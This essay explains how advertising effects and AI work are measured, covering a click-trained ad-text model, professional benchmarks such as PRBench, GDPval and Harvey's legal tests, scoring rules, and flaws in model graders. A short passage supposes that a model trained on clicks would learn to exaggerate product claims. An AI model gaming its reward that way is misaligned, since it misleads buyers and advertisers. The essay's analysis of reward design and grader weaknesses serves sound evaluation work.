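Even an experienced copywriter can rarely tell from sales whether changing a headline helped, which may be one reason marketers' judgement improves so little with years in the job. The calculation also helps explain why the Advertising Research Foundation had such trouble finding pairs with clear sales differences. Because it accepted only pairs with large measured differences, chance probably exaggerated some of those differences.

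An extra 35 cents from the average customer would raise sales by 5 per cent, so an advertisement can be very profitable even when its effect is nearly undetectable in the data. Only three of the 25 experiments had enough statistical power to distinguish reliably between a 50 per cent return and no return at all. Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, whose sales can respond more noticeably.

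Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who did not is cheaper but can badly mislead, because advertisers target people who are already likely to buy. If a view costs half a cent and each sale earns $30, the advertisement pays for itself by persuading one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If viewers were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than others, the comparison would show a gap 600 times as large as the effect needed to break even.

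### Training a model on clicks

Clicks are much easier to count. Suppose 3.1 per cent of views of one version lead to a click and 3.3 per cent of views of another. A similar calculation shows that about 96,000 independent views of each version are enough to tell them apart. Lewis, Rao and Reiley, in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, call clicks the leading example of the new measures that online advertising has made available.

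Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used clicks in place of a rubric. They worked on a tool from Meta, Facebook's owner, that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. For years, advertisers had been running several texts with the same picture, title and audience. The researchers took pairs of these texts and labelled the one with the higher click rate as the better one. They then trained a reward model on the labels, as developers do with people's pairwise comparisons. In the standard method they used, the chance that text A beats text B depends only on the gap between their scores:

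chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 0.5 means a 62 per cent chance. The researchers had also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

Next, they used the scores in reinforcement learning on a small language model. The full reward was

score − β × (distance from the original model's behaviour) − α × (length of the text)

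where β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long. Even a reward built from millions of people's behaviour therefore needed a correction that somebody had to think of.

They called the result AdLlama and tested it for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. The comparison group used a version of the model that had only been trained to imitate selected examples. People and a larger model had written those examples following instructions such as "make clear" and "make actionable", so the test came fairly close to comparing training on outcomes with training on stated criteria. However, it did not include a model trained on a rubric, and AdLlama had received extra training. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 per cent higher click rate than the comparison group, about 3.3 per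 cent of views compared with 3.1 per cent.

The reported standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain of below 1 per cent to about 13 per cent. The interval is wide despite the size of the test because the researchers assigned whole advertisers, rather than single views, to each model, and advertisers differ greatly.

Better writing may not account for the whole gain, either. Advertisers given AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more versions of their text, and Facebook's delivery system favours the versions that perform best. With more versions to choose from, the system could have raised the click rate even if the average text had been no better. The advertiser gets more clicks either way, but the difference matters to a developer who wants to know whether training improved the copy.

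The researchers trained AdLlama in a single round on past advertisements, so it could not learn from how people responded to its own texts. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) adds live testing. A language model writes new texts, a reward model ranks them, and an adaptive test shows the texts that seem to be doing best to more people while still trying the others. In a simulation with 30 candidate texts, this method eventually achieved a higher open rate than the best human-written text. Showing all the texts equally often, or using slates of ten top-ranked texts, kept the open rate near the human average. The reward model helped suggest candidates, but its ranking could not replace the live test.

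### What clicks leave out

Jiang and colleagues say they use clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. The kettle copy ends with "In shops now", so a reader may buy the kettle in a shop without clicking. Most of the retailers in Lewis and Rao's experiments made the great majority of their sales in physical shops. "You've been making tea wrong" might also draw clicks from many curious people who don't need a kettle.

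*RELATE* (2026) describes a training method whose reward includes how often viewers buy or take another desired action, as well as the text's quality and variety. This reward covers more of what an advertiser wants, but the method's designers must still define quality and weigh it against sales, as rubric writers do.

Brand effects are harder to include because they take longer to appear. The Meta test covered only advertisements that seek an immediate response, not those meant to make a brand better known. Its researchers also say their reward did not cover creativity, an advertiser's preferred tone or the variety of advertisements that users see. A manufacturer could gain clicks this month from a style that makes its kettles seem poorly made for years.

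Clicks also don't measure whether a claim is true. If the copywriter changed "50 seconds" to "10 seconds", more people would probably click, and a model trained on those clicks would learn to exaggerate. A grader using the rubric would catch the false claim by checking it against the manufacturer's test records. This is the clearest reason to keep written criteria even when outcome data are available.

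*R^3* (2026) trains a model to rewrite advertisements that break a platform's rules. Rewarding compliance alone produced texts that followed the rules but changed the original far more than necessary, so the researchers added rewards for small edits, fluency and preserving the original meaning. In a three-day live test, advertisers adopted the model's rewrites 21 per cent more often than those of a model trained only on examples.

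## Benchmarks that grade AI on professional work

Share prices and sales figures arrive too slowly for a developer who wants to compare two models within a week, and they are too noisy to distinguish models of similar skill. Developers instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In fields without an answer key, designers ask experts either to write down in advance what a good answer contains or to judge the finished answers. The result also depends on how the designers combine many small verdicts into one number, and changing that method can change a score from 96 per cent to 27 per cent.

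### The 19,356 criteria of PRBench

In November 2025, Scale AI published 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, each with a rubric, in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). A group of 182 professionals wrote the tasks and rubrics. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, the CFA qualification or at least six years' experience. Both groups based the tasks on questions they had asked chatbots or received from clients, and wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task. A second expert then reviewed and edited the work.

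For each criterion, the expert first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight between −10 and 10. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria that apply to it, divided by the sum of the positive weights. A blank page therefore scores zero, compared with 0.25 on the kettle rubric.

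Each criterion had to be correct and self-contained, cover only one thing, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer met it. The experts were also supposed to avoid repetition and "cover all aspects of a perfect response".

The two sample rubrics in the paper show how hard these rules are to follow. In the finance sample, a user asks how a bank can keep enough cash-like assets to satisfy its regulator during a market shock, which warning signs to watch for and what steps to take. The rubric has 17 criteria worth 124 points. One criterion gives 10 points for listing all four steps the expert had in mind and none for listing three, although atomic criteria are not supposed to combine several requirements. No criterion deducts points for a false statement or covers whether the proposed steps would raise enough cash, which the bank would surely want to know.

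The legal sample concerns a man charged with wiretapping because he filmed a police officer. At least four criteria give points for versions of the same argument, that the officer could not reasonably expect his words to stay private, so a lawyer who makes it well gets credit for it several times. Two rubrics out of 1,100 are weak evidence about the rest, although the researchers chose these two to print.

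### Approving a list and applying it

Experts who had not written the rubrics reviewed each finished criterion and agreed 93.9 per cent of the time that it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. In a separate test on 101 tasks, two experts marked whether answers from two AI models met each criterion. Their kappa was only 0.589.

The two figures are compatible because experts can approve a criterion and still disagree about whether it has been met. Two analysts might both think that a memo should give a reason for its growth rate, but disagree about whether "in line with management's guidance" is a reason. If the experts marked about half the criteria as met, a kappa of 0.589 means they gave the same verdict about 79 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.589 × 0.5). On a rubric with 17 criteria, they would disagree about three or four. Agreement was still higher than on most of the criteria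 in the German economics tasks, and Akyürek and colleagues report more agreement than an earlier medical benchmark found, by a related measure.

The 93.9 per cent is also easier to achieve than it looks, because it is not corrected for chance and a reviewer has little reason to reject a sensible criterion that somebody else has already written.

More importantly, the review could not show whether a rubric was complete. If someone deleted "Calculates the value per share correctly" from the memo rubric, reviewers who had approved all six criteria would still approve the other five, which are as accurate and relevant as before, and agreement would stay at 100 per cent. Deleting the most debatable criteria would raise agreement. The expert who edited each task earlier may have filled some gaps, but the 93.9 per cent does not measure how many remained.

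A better test would be to have two experts write criteria for the same task without seeing each other's lists. Suppose one writes 16 criteria and the other writes 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches in much the same way:

estimated total = 16 × 15 / 10 = 24

The two lists together contain 21 different criteria, so about three are missing from both, and eight are missing from the longer list. The estimate assumes that the two experts' omissions are independent. Experts with the same training probably overlook the same things, in which case the true total is higher.

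Benchmark designers do not seem to agree on how long a complete list of criteria is. PRBench borrows its scoring formula from HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released earlier in 2025 and which covers conversations about health. ProfBench, by Wang and colleagues (also 2025), includes finance and consulting. The newest and largest benchmark is by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks in which an AI agent must read a client's files and produce a document such as a memo for a company's board.

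| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | 10 |
| PRBench | 1,100 | 19,356 | 18 |
| ProfBench | 80 | 2,448 | 31 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 1,250 | over 75,000 | 60 |

A longer list of criteria is not necessarily more complete, because a board memo needs more criteria than a reply to a patient. In one of Harvey's tasks, the agent reviews a $458 million acquisition to find the contracts that the change of ownership would affect. The rubric has 57 criteria, but they cover only the nine legal issues that the task writers planted in the files, so the agent would get no credit for finding another.

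### Asking experts which piece of work is better

OpenAI's own benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses experts' rankings as its main measure instead of lists of criteria. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their real work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, comparing AI models' work with a human professional's.

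An expert making this comparison can reward a merit that nobody anticipated, so incomplete lists are not a problem. But each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the researchers collected 1,980 for each model, so they also trained an automated grader. It agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent agreement among the experts themselves.

The GDPval experts' 71 per cent agreement would be a kappa of 0.42 if they had to pick a winner every time and each side won half the contests, since chance would then produce 50 per cent agreement. They could also declare ties, which would change the calculation. PRBench's kappa was higher, at 0.589, but its experts only had to recognise whether an answer contained something, whereas GDPval's had to decide which spreadsheet or report they preferred. With almost 2,000 comparisons, most of the random disagreement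 cancels out in a model's final score, but any preferences the experts share still affect it.

The experts who graded GDPval may have favoured good layout. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with work they judged as good as or better than the human's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. It was especially strong on formatting and slide design, while GPT-5 was especially strong on accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check how its documents looked, among other things, its win rate rose by five percentage points. GPT-5 and a more expensive version of it led on PRBench, which has no category for visual design. The tasks also differed, since GDPval asked for files and PRBench asked for chat replies. Still, GPT-5, the runner-up on GDPval, might have better served a client who cares mainly about the numbers.

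The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. Patwardhan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A win also shows only that one piece of work is better than another, so a poor memo could win if the professional's memo was worse.

Patwardhan and colleagues also exclude tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people, and they put all the necessary background in the request. The judges could use their tacit knowledge when comparing the results, so the method partly meets Polanyi's objection to written criteria. But a model could do well without any of the knowledge an analyst picks up from years of dealing with one company's managers.

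These results are now out of date. The top score on Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard is 79.9 per cent on the 220 public tasks, though it may not be strictly comparable with the 2025 figures. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than the previous Astra. Because the test is internal, outside experts cannot check whether they would prefer the same work.

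### Three memos and three ways to add up

Even when everyone agrees on which criteria a piece of work meets, the rule for combining them can change the verdict. The earlier rubric can be used to mark three memos on the pump company. The original memo gave no reason for its growth rate and did not show the value at a higher discount rate. A second memo, by another analyst, included both but copied the company's debt from old accounts. It loses 4 points for using the wrong accounts and 2 for contradicting the latest ones, leaving 14 out of 20. A third memo meets every criterion.

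| Memo | Weighted score | Credit only if every criterion is met | Zero for a factual error, otherwise the weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason for growth rate, no second discount rate | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Out-of-date debt figure | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Meets every criterion | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

The memo with the wrong debt figure ranks above the original by weighted score, but last if a factual error reduces a memo's score to zero. An investor would probably prefer the second ranking, because she can ask an analyst to explain a growth rate but may never notice an old debt figure. If these memos were a model's answers on a benchmark, its success rate could be reported as 78, 55 or 33 per cent, depending on which average was used.

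Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reports two of these measures. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) most often use what they call gate-and-score. An output first has to pass a basic check, such as whether a file opens or a machine tool would collide with something, and gets zero if it fails. If it passes, it can earn partial credit for quality. The pass rate is the share of tasks with full marks, and the score is the average including partial credit. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives both for 122 public tasks:

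| Model | Pass rate | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra by one measure and loses to it by the other. The gaps are small, but the choice of measure can affect how a company markets its models, as a newer pair shows. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* listings, GPT-6.2 Astra now leads with a pass rate of 47.5 per cent, 0.6 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. When OpenAI launched that model, it used partial credit and announced a lead of 5.5 points over Fable. IBTimes UK adds that Fable's score covered only 113 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had taken over. If those nine counted as failures, Fable's pass rate would drop from 46.9 to about 43.4 per cent.

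### Meeting 96 per cent of criteria and passing 27 per cent of tasks

Harvey gives no credit for a task unless the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of an acquisition's ten risks is not 80 per cent useful, because either of the missing two could change the price or surface after the deal has closed.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) tested 44 models on 120 of Harvey's unpublished tasks. Its results from November 19, 2026 show how much this rule differs from an average. Two model graders marked each document, and Vals AI averaged their results.

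| Model | Tasks with every criterion met | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Wonder Full | 23.3% | 96.1% |
| Wonder | 23.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Muse Ember | 25.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 94.6% |

Muse Ember ranks fifth by criteria met but second by tasks passed. With 120 tasks, the standard error of a pass rate near 25 per cent is about four percentage points, so its higher rank by tasks passed may be due to chance. It is harder to attribute to chance the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is less than 2 percentage points by criteria met and almost 11 by tasks passed.

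If a model has a chance *p* of meeting each criterion, and its failures are independent, its chance of meeting all *n* criteria is *pⁿ*. The table uses the average rubric lengths of the four benchmarks described earlier.

| Criteria in the rubric | Each met 90% of the time | Each met 96.3% of the time | Each met 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 69% | 90% |
| 18 | 15% | 51% | 83% |
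| 31 | 4% | 31% | 73% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 10% | 55% |

A model that meets 96.3 per cent of criteria would therefore pass about half its tasks if the rubrics were as long as PRBench's, but only a tenth if they were as long as Harvey's. Gemini 4 Argon did better than a tenth, passing 27 per cent, probably because its failures were concentrated in the harder tasks. A pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the rubrics required.

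The same arithmetic makes this rule sensitive to mistakes in the rubric. Vals AI reports that, before its latest run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met. If each was in a different task, even a perfect lawyer would have failed 14 per cent of the tasks. The average share of criteria met would have fallen by about a quarter of 1 per cent, assuming that the unpublished rubrics are as long as the public ones. Grading mistakes have a similar effect. If a grader wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the criteria that a flawless document meets, the document has only a 55 per cent chance of passing a rubric with 60 criteria.

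PRBench's rubrics would not be reliable enough for such a rule. If the 6.1 per cent of criteria that reviewers rejected were spread randomly across the rubrics, about two-thirds of rubrics with 17 criteria would contain at least one that an expert thought wrong or irrelevant. Rejected criteria probably cluster in the worse rubrics, so the real share may be lower.

All-or-nothing scoring removes the need to choose weights, and a rubric can count the same point four times without distorting the result, because an answer either makes the point or fails. It also exposes omissions that an average hides. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers AA-Briefcase, a test in which models search thousands of emails, messages and transcripts. When the test launched, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of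 them on only 3 per cent of tasks. Stronger models satisfied the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources, and a client is likely to be paying for those details.

The rule penalises a formatting error as heavily as a missed lawsuit. Some of Harvey's criteria concern formatting, which a partner could correct in a minute. The rule may also demand more than professionals deliver. At least half of the brokers' valuation models that Green and colleagues audited had three or more errors. Those models would all fail under this rule if the rubric had a criterion against errors, yet clients kept paying for brokers' research. A pass rate of 27 per cent does not show that an AI model is worse than a junior lawyer unless junior lawyers have done the same tasks under the same rule.

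A compromise is to give a zero only for serious faults. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of Harvey's test, and its main measure is the share of tasks in which every criterion is met. According to IBTimes UK, the current version also gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. A rubric that lists what a document should contain might not cover such an error. The company's overall index of AI models includes a test that gives no credit if the model breaks a safety rule, another that requires every criterion to be met, and a third that ranks work by pairwise comparison. Evaluators have not settled on one method. Developers who turn a benchmark into a training reward also have to choose a method, and their choice affects what the model learns.

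### The 12 per cent on GDPx

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, published GDPx on November 2, 2026. It wanted longer and messier tasks than GDPval's. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task based on a mock deal in which a private equity fund buys about 62 per cent of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files and has up to eight hours for each task.

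Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12 per cent. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that some fields use pass-or-fail marks and others a continuous score, and that SemiAnalysis averages three attempts and then weights 11 fields equally. The 12 per cent is therefore not a share of tasks, although Under30CEO writes that the model cleared 12 per cent of the work. The ranking also depends on which fields are included. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that safety filters held back Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first.

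Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. These are strikingly low compared with the best results on other recent tests of the same professions:

| Test | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Law: Harvey's tasks, run by Vals AI | Criteria met | 96.3% |
| Law: SnorkelLegal | Tasks passed at the first attempt | 46.0% |
| Law: Harvey's tasks, run by Vals AI | Tasks with every criterion met | 27.1% |
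| Law: GDPx | Field score | 0% |
| Finance: SnorkelFinance 2.0 | Tasks passed at the first attempt | 25.1% |
| Finance: MBABench 2.0 (building financial models in spreadsheets) | Tasks passed | 15.8% |
| Finance: GDPx | Field score | Above zero for one model only |

The tasks differ in difficulty as well as in scoring, so nobody can tell from this table what share of legal work AI can do. A test on which every model scores zero also can't show which model is best at law, or whether a new model is an improvement.

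Tamindir adds that the 14 firms that wrote the GDPx tasks sell training data to AI companies. These firms have a commercial reason to show that current models fail at expert work, just as OpenAI has a reason to show that its models succeed. Both interests are good reasons to check the tasks and the scoring rule before quoting the results, though neither interest makes the results wrong.

### Which occupations have a benchmark

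Most occupations have no benchmark. Patwardhan and colleagues started with wage data on 831 occupations and selected 44. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP and chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks were digital, a threshold that OpenAI calls a starting point. SemiAnalysis left out government, real estate and insurance because it expects AI to earn its first large revenues elsewhere. Harvey's benchmark covers 24 areas of legal practice, but Grupen and colleagues note that large law firms have hundreds.

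To find gaps in coverage, Sun and colleagues sorted office and other computer-based work into 55 fields, then used a language model to help match 16 earlier benchmarks to them. GDPval covered 16 of the fields, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, covered 14. Thirteen fields had no benchmark. Agents' Last Exam has tasks in all 55 fields, but few in some of them. Of the 122 public tasks in version 1.1, 19 are in business and finance, two are legal and one is in the social sciences.

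A benchmark that covers an occupation also may test only some of its work. The finance examples in Agents' Last Exam include turning a company's annual report into a structured table and calculating the price of an option. Both tasks are useful to an analyst, and a program can check them against a reference answer, but there is no such answer for the growth rate in a valuation memo.

Sun and colleagues require an output that a program can check or that an unambiguous rubric can tie to something observable. Their example of a task they would reject is designing a role-playing game with monsters, because it has no objective target. Reproducing an existing game is acceptable because software can compare the copy with the original. By this standard, "write an advertisement for the Harrow kettle" would not qualify. None of GDPx's 11 fields covers advertising, and neither PRBench nor Harvey's benchmark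 tests it. Asking for a copy of an existing advertisement in a new size would make the kettle task verifiable, but it would test a production assistant's work rather than a copywriter's.

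## Tests of AI models as graders

When an AI model grades the work, its mistakes add to any faults in the rubric, and some of these mistakes are hard to detect because the model makes them so consistently.

### What a model grader reads and returns

A model grader is usually an ordinary language model with special instructions. A program sends it the original request, an answer and one or more criteria, sometimes with a sample solution, and the grader replies in a fixed form. For the kettle advertisement, the grader might receive the copy and the criterion "Gives a reason to prefer this kettle to others", then return a sentence of explanation and the word "met". The program records that word, repeats the process for the other criteria and computes the weighted score. Other graders give a mark from 1 to 5, or compare two answers and name the better one.

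To check a grader, researchers ask experts to judge some of the same answers without seeing its marks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal expert rescored 323 answers that GPT-5.4 had marked, with help from two students who looked up every law cited. The human team agreed with the model in 89 per cent of cases where it gave the lowest mark and 90 per cent where it gave the highest. They differed more in the middle of the scale, and the model was about half a point stricter on average. This strictness hardly affects a ranking, but it could fail work that an expert would pass.

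A grader can also have high overall agreement with an expert and still be useless. Suppose 10 out of 100 memos make a claim that the accounts contradict. A grader that passes every memo agrees with the expert 90 per cent of the time but catches none of the false claims. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore recommends measuring, for each line of a checklist, how often the grader accepts work that should fail and how often it rejects work that should pass. In this example, the first rate is 100 per cent and the second is zero.

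### The whole rubric or one piece at a time

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, found that giving a model one small question at a time made grading worse, even though human judges seem to agree better on narrow criteria. The study compared five methods. The simplest gives the model the whole rubric at once. The others have a model rewrite the rubric first, present the rubric as a list of items, split its criteria into smaller ones, or use a program called DSPy to search for better instructions.

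The researchers tried these methods with five models on four sets of work that experts had already scored: argumentative essays, long answers about biology, biology tasks for AI agents, and attempts to get harmful content out of a model. They measured the average gap between the model's score and the expert's, adjusted so that different scales could be compared.

Giving the model the whole rubric reduced this gap by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. If the gap was adjusted by dividing it by the width of the scale, marks from 1 to 5 would be 0.4 to 1 point closer to the expert's. Some of the gain may come from better models, since the baselines included the smallest version of GPT-4.1. Splitting the criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. A list of items helped only with small models or long rubrics, if at all.

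One possible reason is that criteria interact, as Sadler argued about essays. A grader given only the criterion on growth cannot detect that the analyst raised her growth rate for inflation but forgot to raise her discount rate.

In a small pilot, the best AI model graded about as well as non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues advise developers to check a grader against experts in the field before using it.

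### How a grader can be consistent and wrong

A tired examiner may give the same essay two different marks. Developers can largely prevent this inconsistency in a model by setting it to always output its most probable reply, but that reply may be wrong.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models, including the strongest available in April 2026. In each comparison, a model chose the better of two answers. The researchers repeated the same comparisons three to five times to test consistency and showed each pair in both orders to test for bias.

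Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most consistent of the models tested, with a reliability of 0.992 between runs. It also had the strongest position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer came first, or whichever came second. Its share of verdicts for one position was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased grader. If it always named a winner, it must have contradicted itself on at least 38 of every 100 pairs by choosing the same position after the answers were swapped.

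Averaging five runs of Qwen would preserve this bias, just as adding people to a panel would preserve a preference for long memos that they all share. A grader that marks one answer at a time against a rubric can't favor an answer for its position, but it can repeat other mistakes just as consistently. For example, it might always accept "in line with management's guidance" as a reason for a growth rate, whatever the rate.

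The next table gives Cohen's kappa for six of the graders on MT-Bench, where the labels show which chatbot answer experts preferred, and JudgeBench, where they show which answer was objectively correct. It also gives position bias, where 0 means none.

| Grader | Kappa with experts' preferences | Kappa with correct answers | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.038 |
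| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.192 |

The strongest models were much better at identifying correct answers than at predicting preferences. Llama ranked fifth of 21 on preferences but second from last on correctness, plausibly because a grader has to follow a solution to mark it. A developer who chose a grader by its agreement with people's preferences could therefore pick one that is bad at checking an analyst's calculations.

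Norman and colleagues emphasise that percentage agreement makes graders look more reliable than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 85 per cent of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at one in three, but correcting for that would reduce 85 per cent only to a kappa of about 0.77. The percentage excludes pairs that the experts called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so the graders probably had trouble recognising when experts thought two answers were equally good.

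The graders showed almost no preference for longer answers, a well-known fault of earlier graders, but the study used only one set of instructions. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning in models that have it, so those models might grade better in normal use.

High agreement with existing labels does not prove that a grader is valid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), graders that ignored the quality they were supposed to judge still reproduced 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five public test sets.

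### Reversing the criterion or the answer

A rubric is useful only if the verdict depends on both the criterion and the work. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a grader's verdicts from the text of each criterion alone. The classifiers did better than chance on HealthBench's medical criteria and on criteria for research reports. They scored above 0.5, and in some cases above 0.8, on standard measures where 1 is perfect.

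That result could be harmless, because anyone could guess some verdicts from the criteria. Almost every advertisement makes clear what the product is, for example, and fewer give a good reason to buy it. The researchers therefore ran two further tests. In the first, a model wrote one answer to meet a medical criterion and another to violate it. The grader marked both, and its verdicts differed as expected in only 37.7 per cent of 493 pairs.

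The second test reversed the meaning of each criterion and left the answer unchanged. For example, "States the price" would become "Does not state the price". The grader's verdict should have changed every time, but it changed in only 16.8 per cent of cases for answers by one model and 32.2 per cent for answers by another. Verdicts decided by coin toss would have changed half the time, so the grader's verdicts seem to have depended little on what the criterion meant.

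The grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the test answers, and some of these may have been faulty despite a manual check. Bagaria and colleagues deny that the grader's limited ability explains their findings, but they tested only one grader, so they could not establish that. A stronger model might do far better, and a developer can check this cheaply by running the same tests.

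### Human drafts in eighth place

Some graders also seem to prefer writing by AI. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 105 people who had written research papers on AI to compare literature reviews on topics they knew, without telling them who or what had written each draft. Like a valuation memo, a literature review requires selecting evidence and building an argument from it. Human drafts won 77 per cent of the decisive comparisons with AI drafts.

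The researchers converted about 3,000 expert judgements into Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They then had an AI model, Qwen3-235B, judge a sample of 500 comparisons.

| Writer | Rating from experts | Rating from the model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
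| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The grader ranked humans eighth among the ten kinds of writer. But it ranked the nine AI systems in the same order as the experts did, except for two swaps between adjacent systems, so a developer who had tested it only on AI drafts would have thought it excellent.

Two model graders agreed with each other on the better draft about 75 per cent of the time, but the first agreed with the experts only 61 per cent of the time, so checking it against a second model would not have exposed the problem. Zhao and colleagues infer that both models favour fluent, polished text and give too little weight to whether the argument is sound.

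A blogger found a similar pattern in a blind comparison of human paragraphs and AI rewrites. The blogger preferred the human version in 90 per cent of cases, while a model grader chose it in 5 per cent. This is one person's judgement, but it concerns prose style, which matters a great deal in advertising. A grader that chooses this way might reject the line about the mug in favour of a smoother, more familiar one.

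### Whether a paying client would accept the work

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Scale AI's research group built the Remote Labor Index from 240 freelance projects. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered, without using a rubric. One project is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

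The judges decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the professional's. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Three people judge each project, and the majority decides. Scale Labs puts their agreement at 94.4 per cent, but high agreement is likely when nearly every project fails. If each judge passed a random 2.5 per cent of projects, two judges would agree 95 per cent of the time.

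The best agent automated 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8 per cent. Part of the rise came from raising the spending limit from $30 to $150 a project and adding a second AI agent to criticise Fable 5's drafts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 per cent for the model of that name, compared with 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, dates the new result to November 9 and cautions that it does not mean AI could take over 41.3 per cent of jobs.

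Because human judging is slow and expensive, the researchers also built an automated judge, which the Center for AI Safety describes in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This agent opened both pieces of work in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its threshold to match human verdicts on four earlier models, then tried it on two new ones.

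| Work by | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge still ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could be useful for tracking relative progress. But it accepted two to three times as much of the new models' work as it should have, and the researchers kept their human judges.

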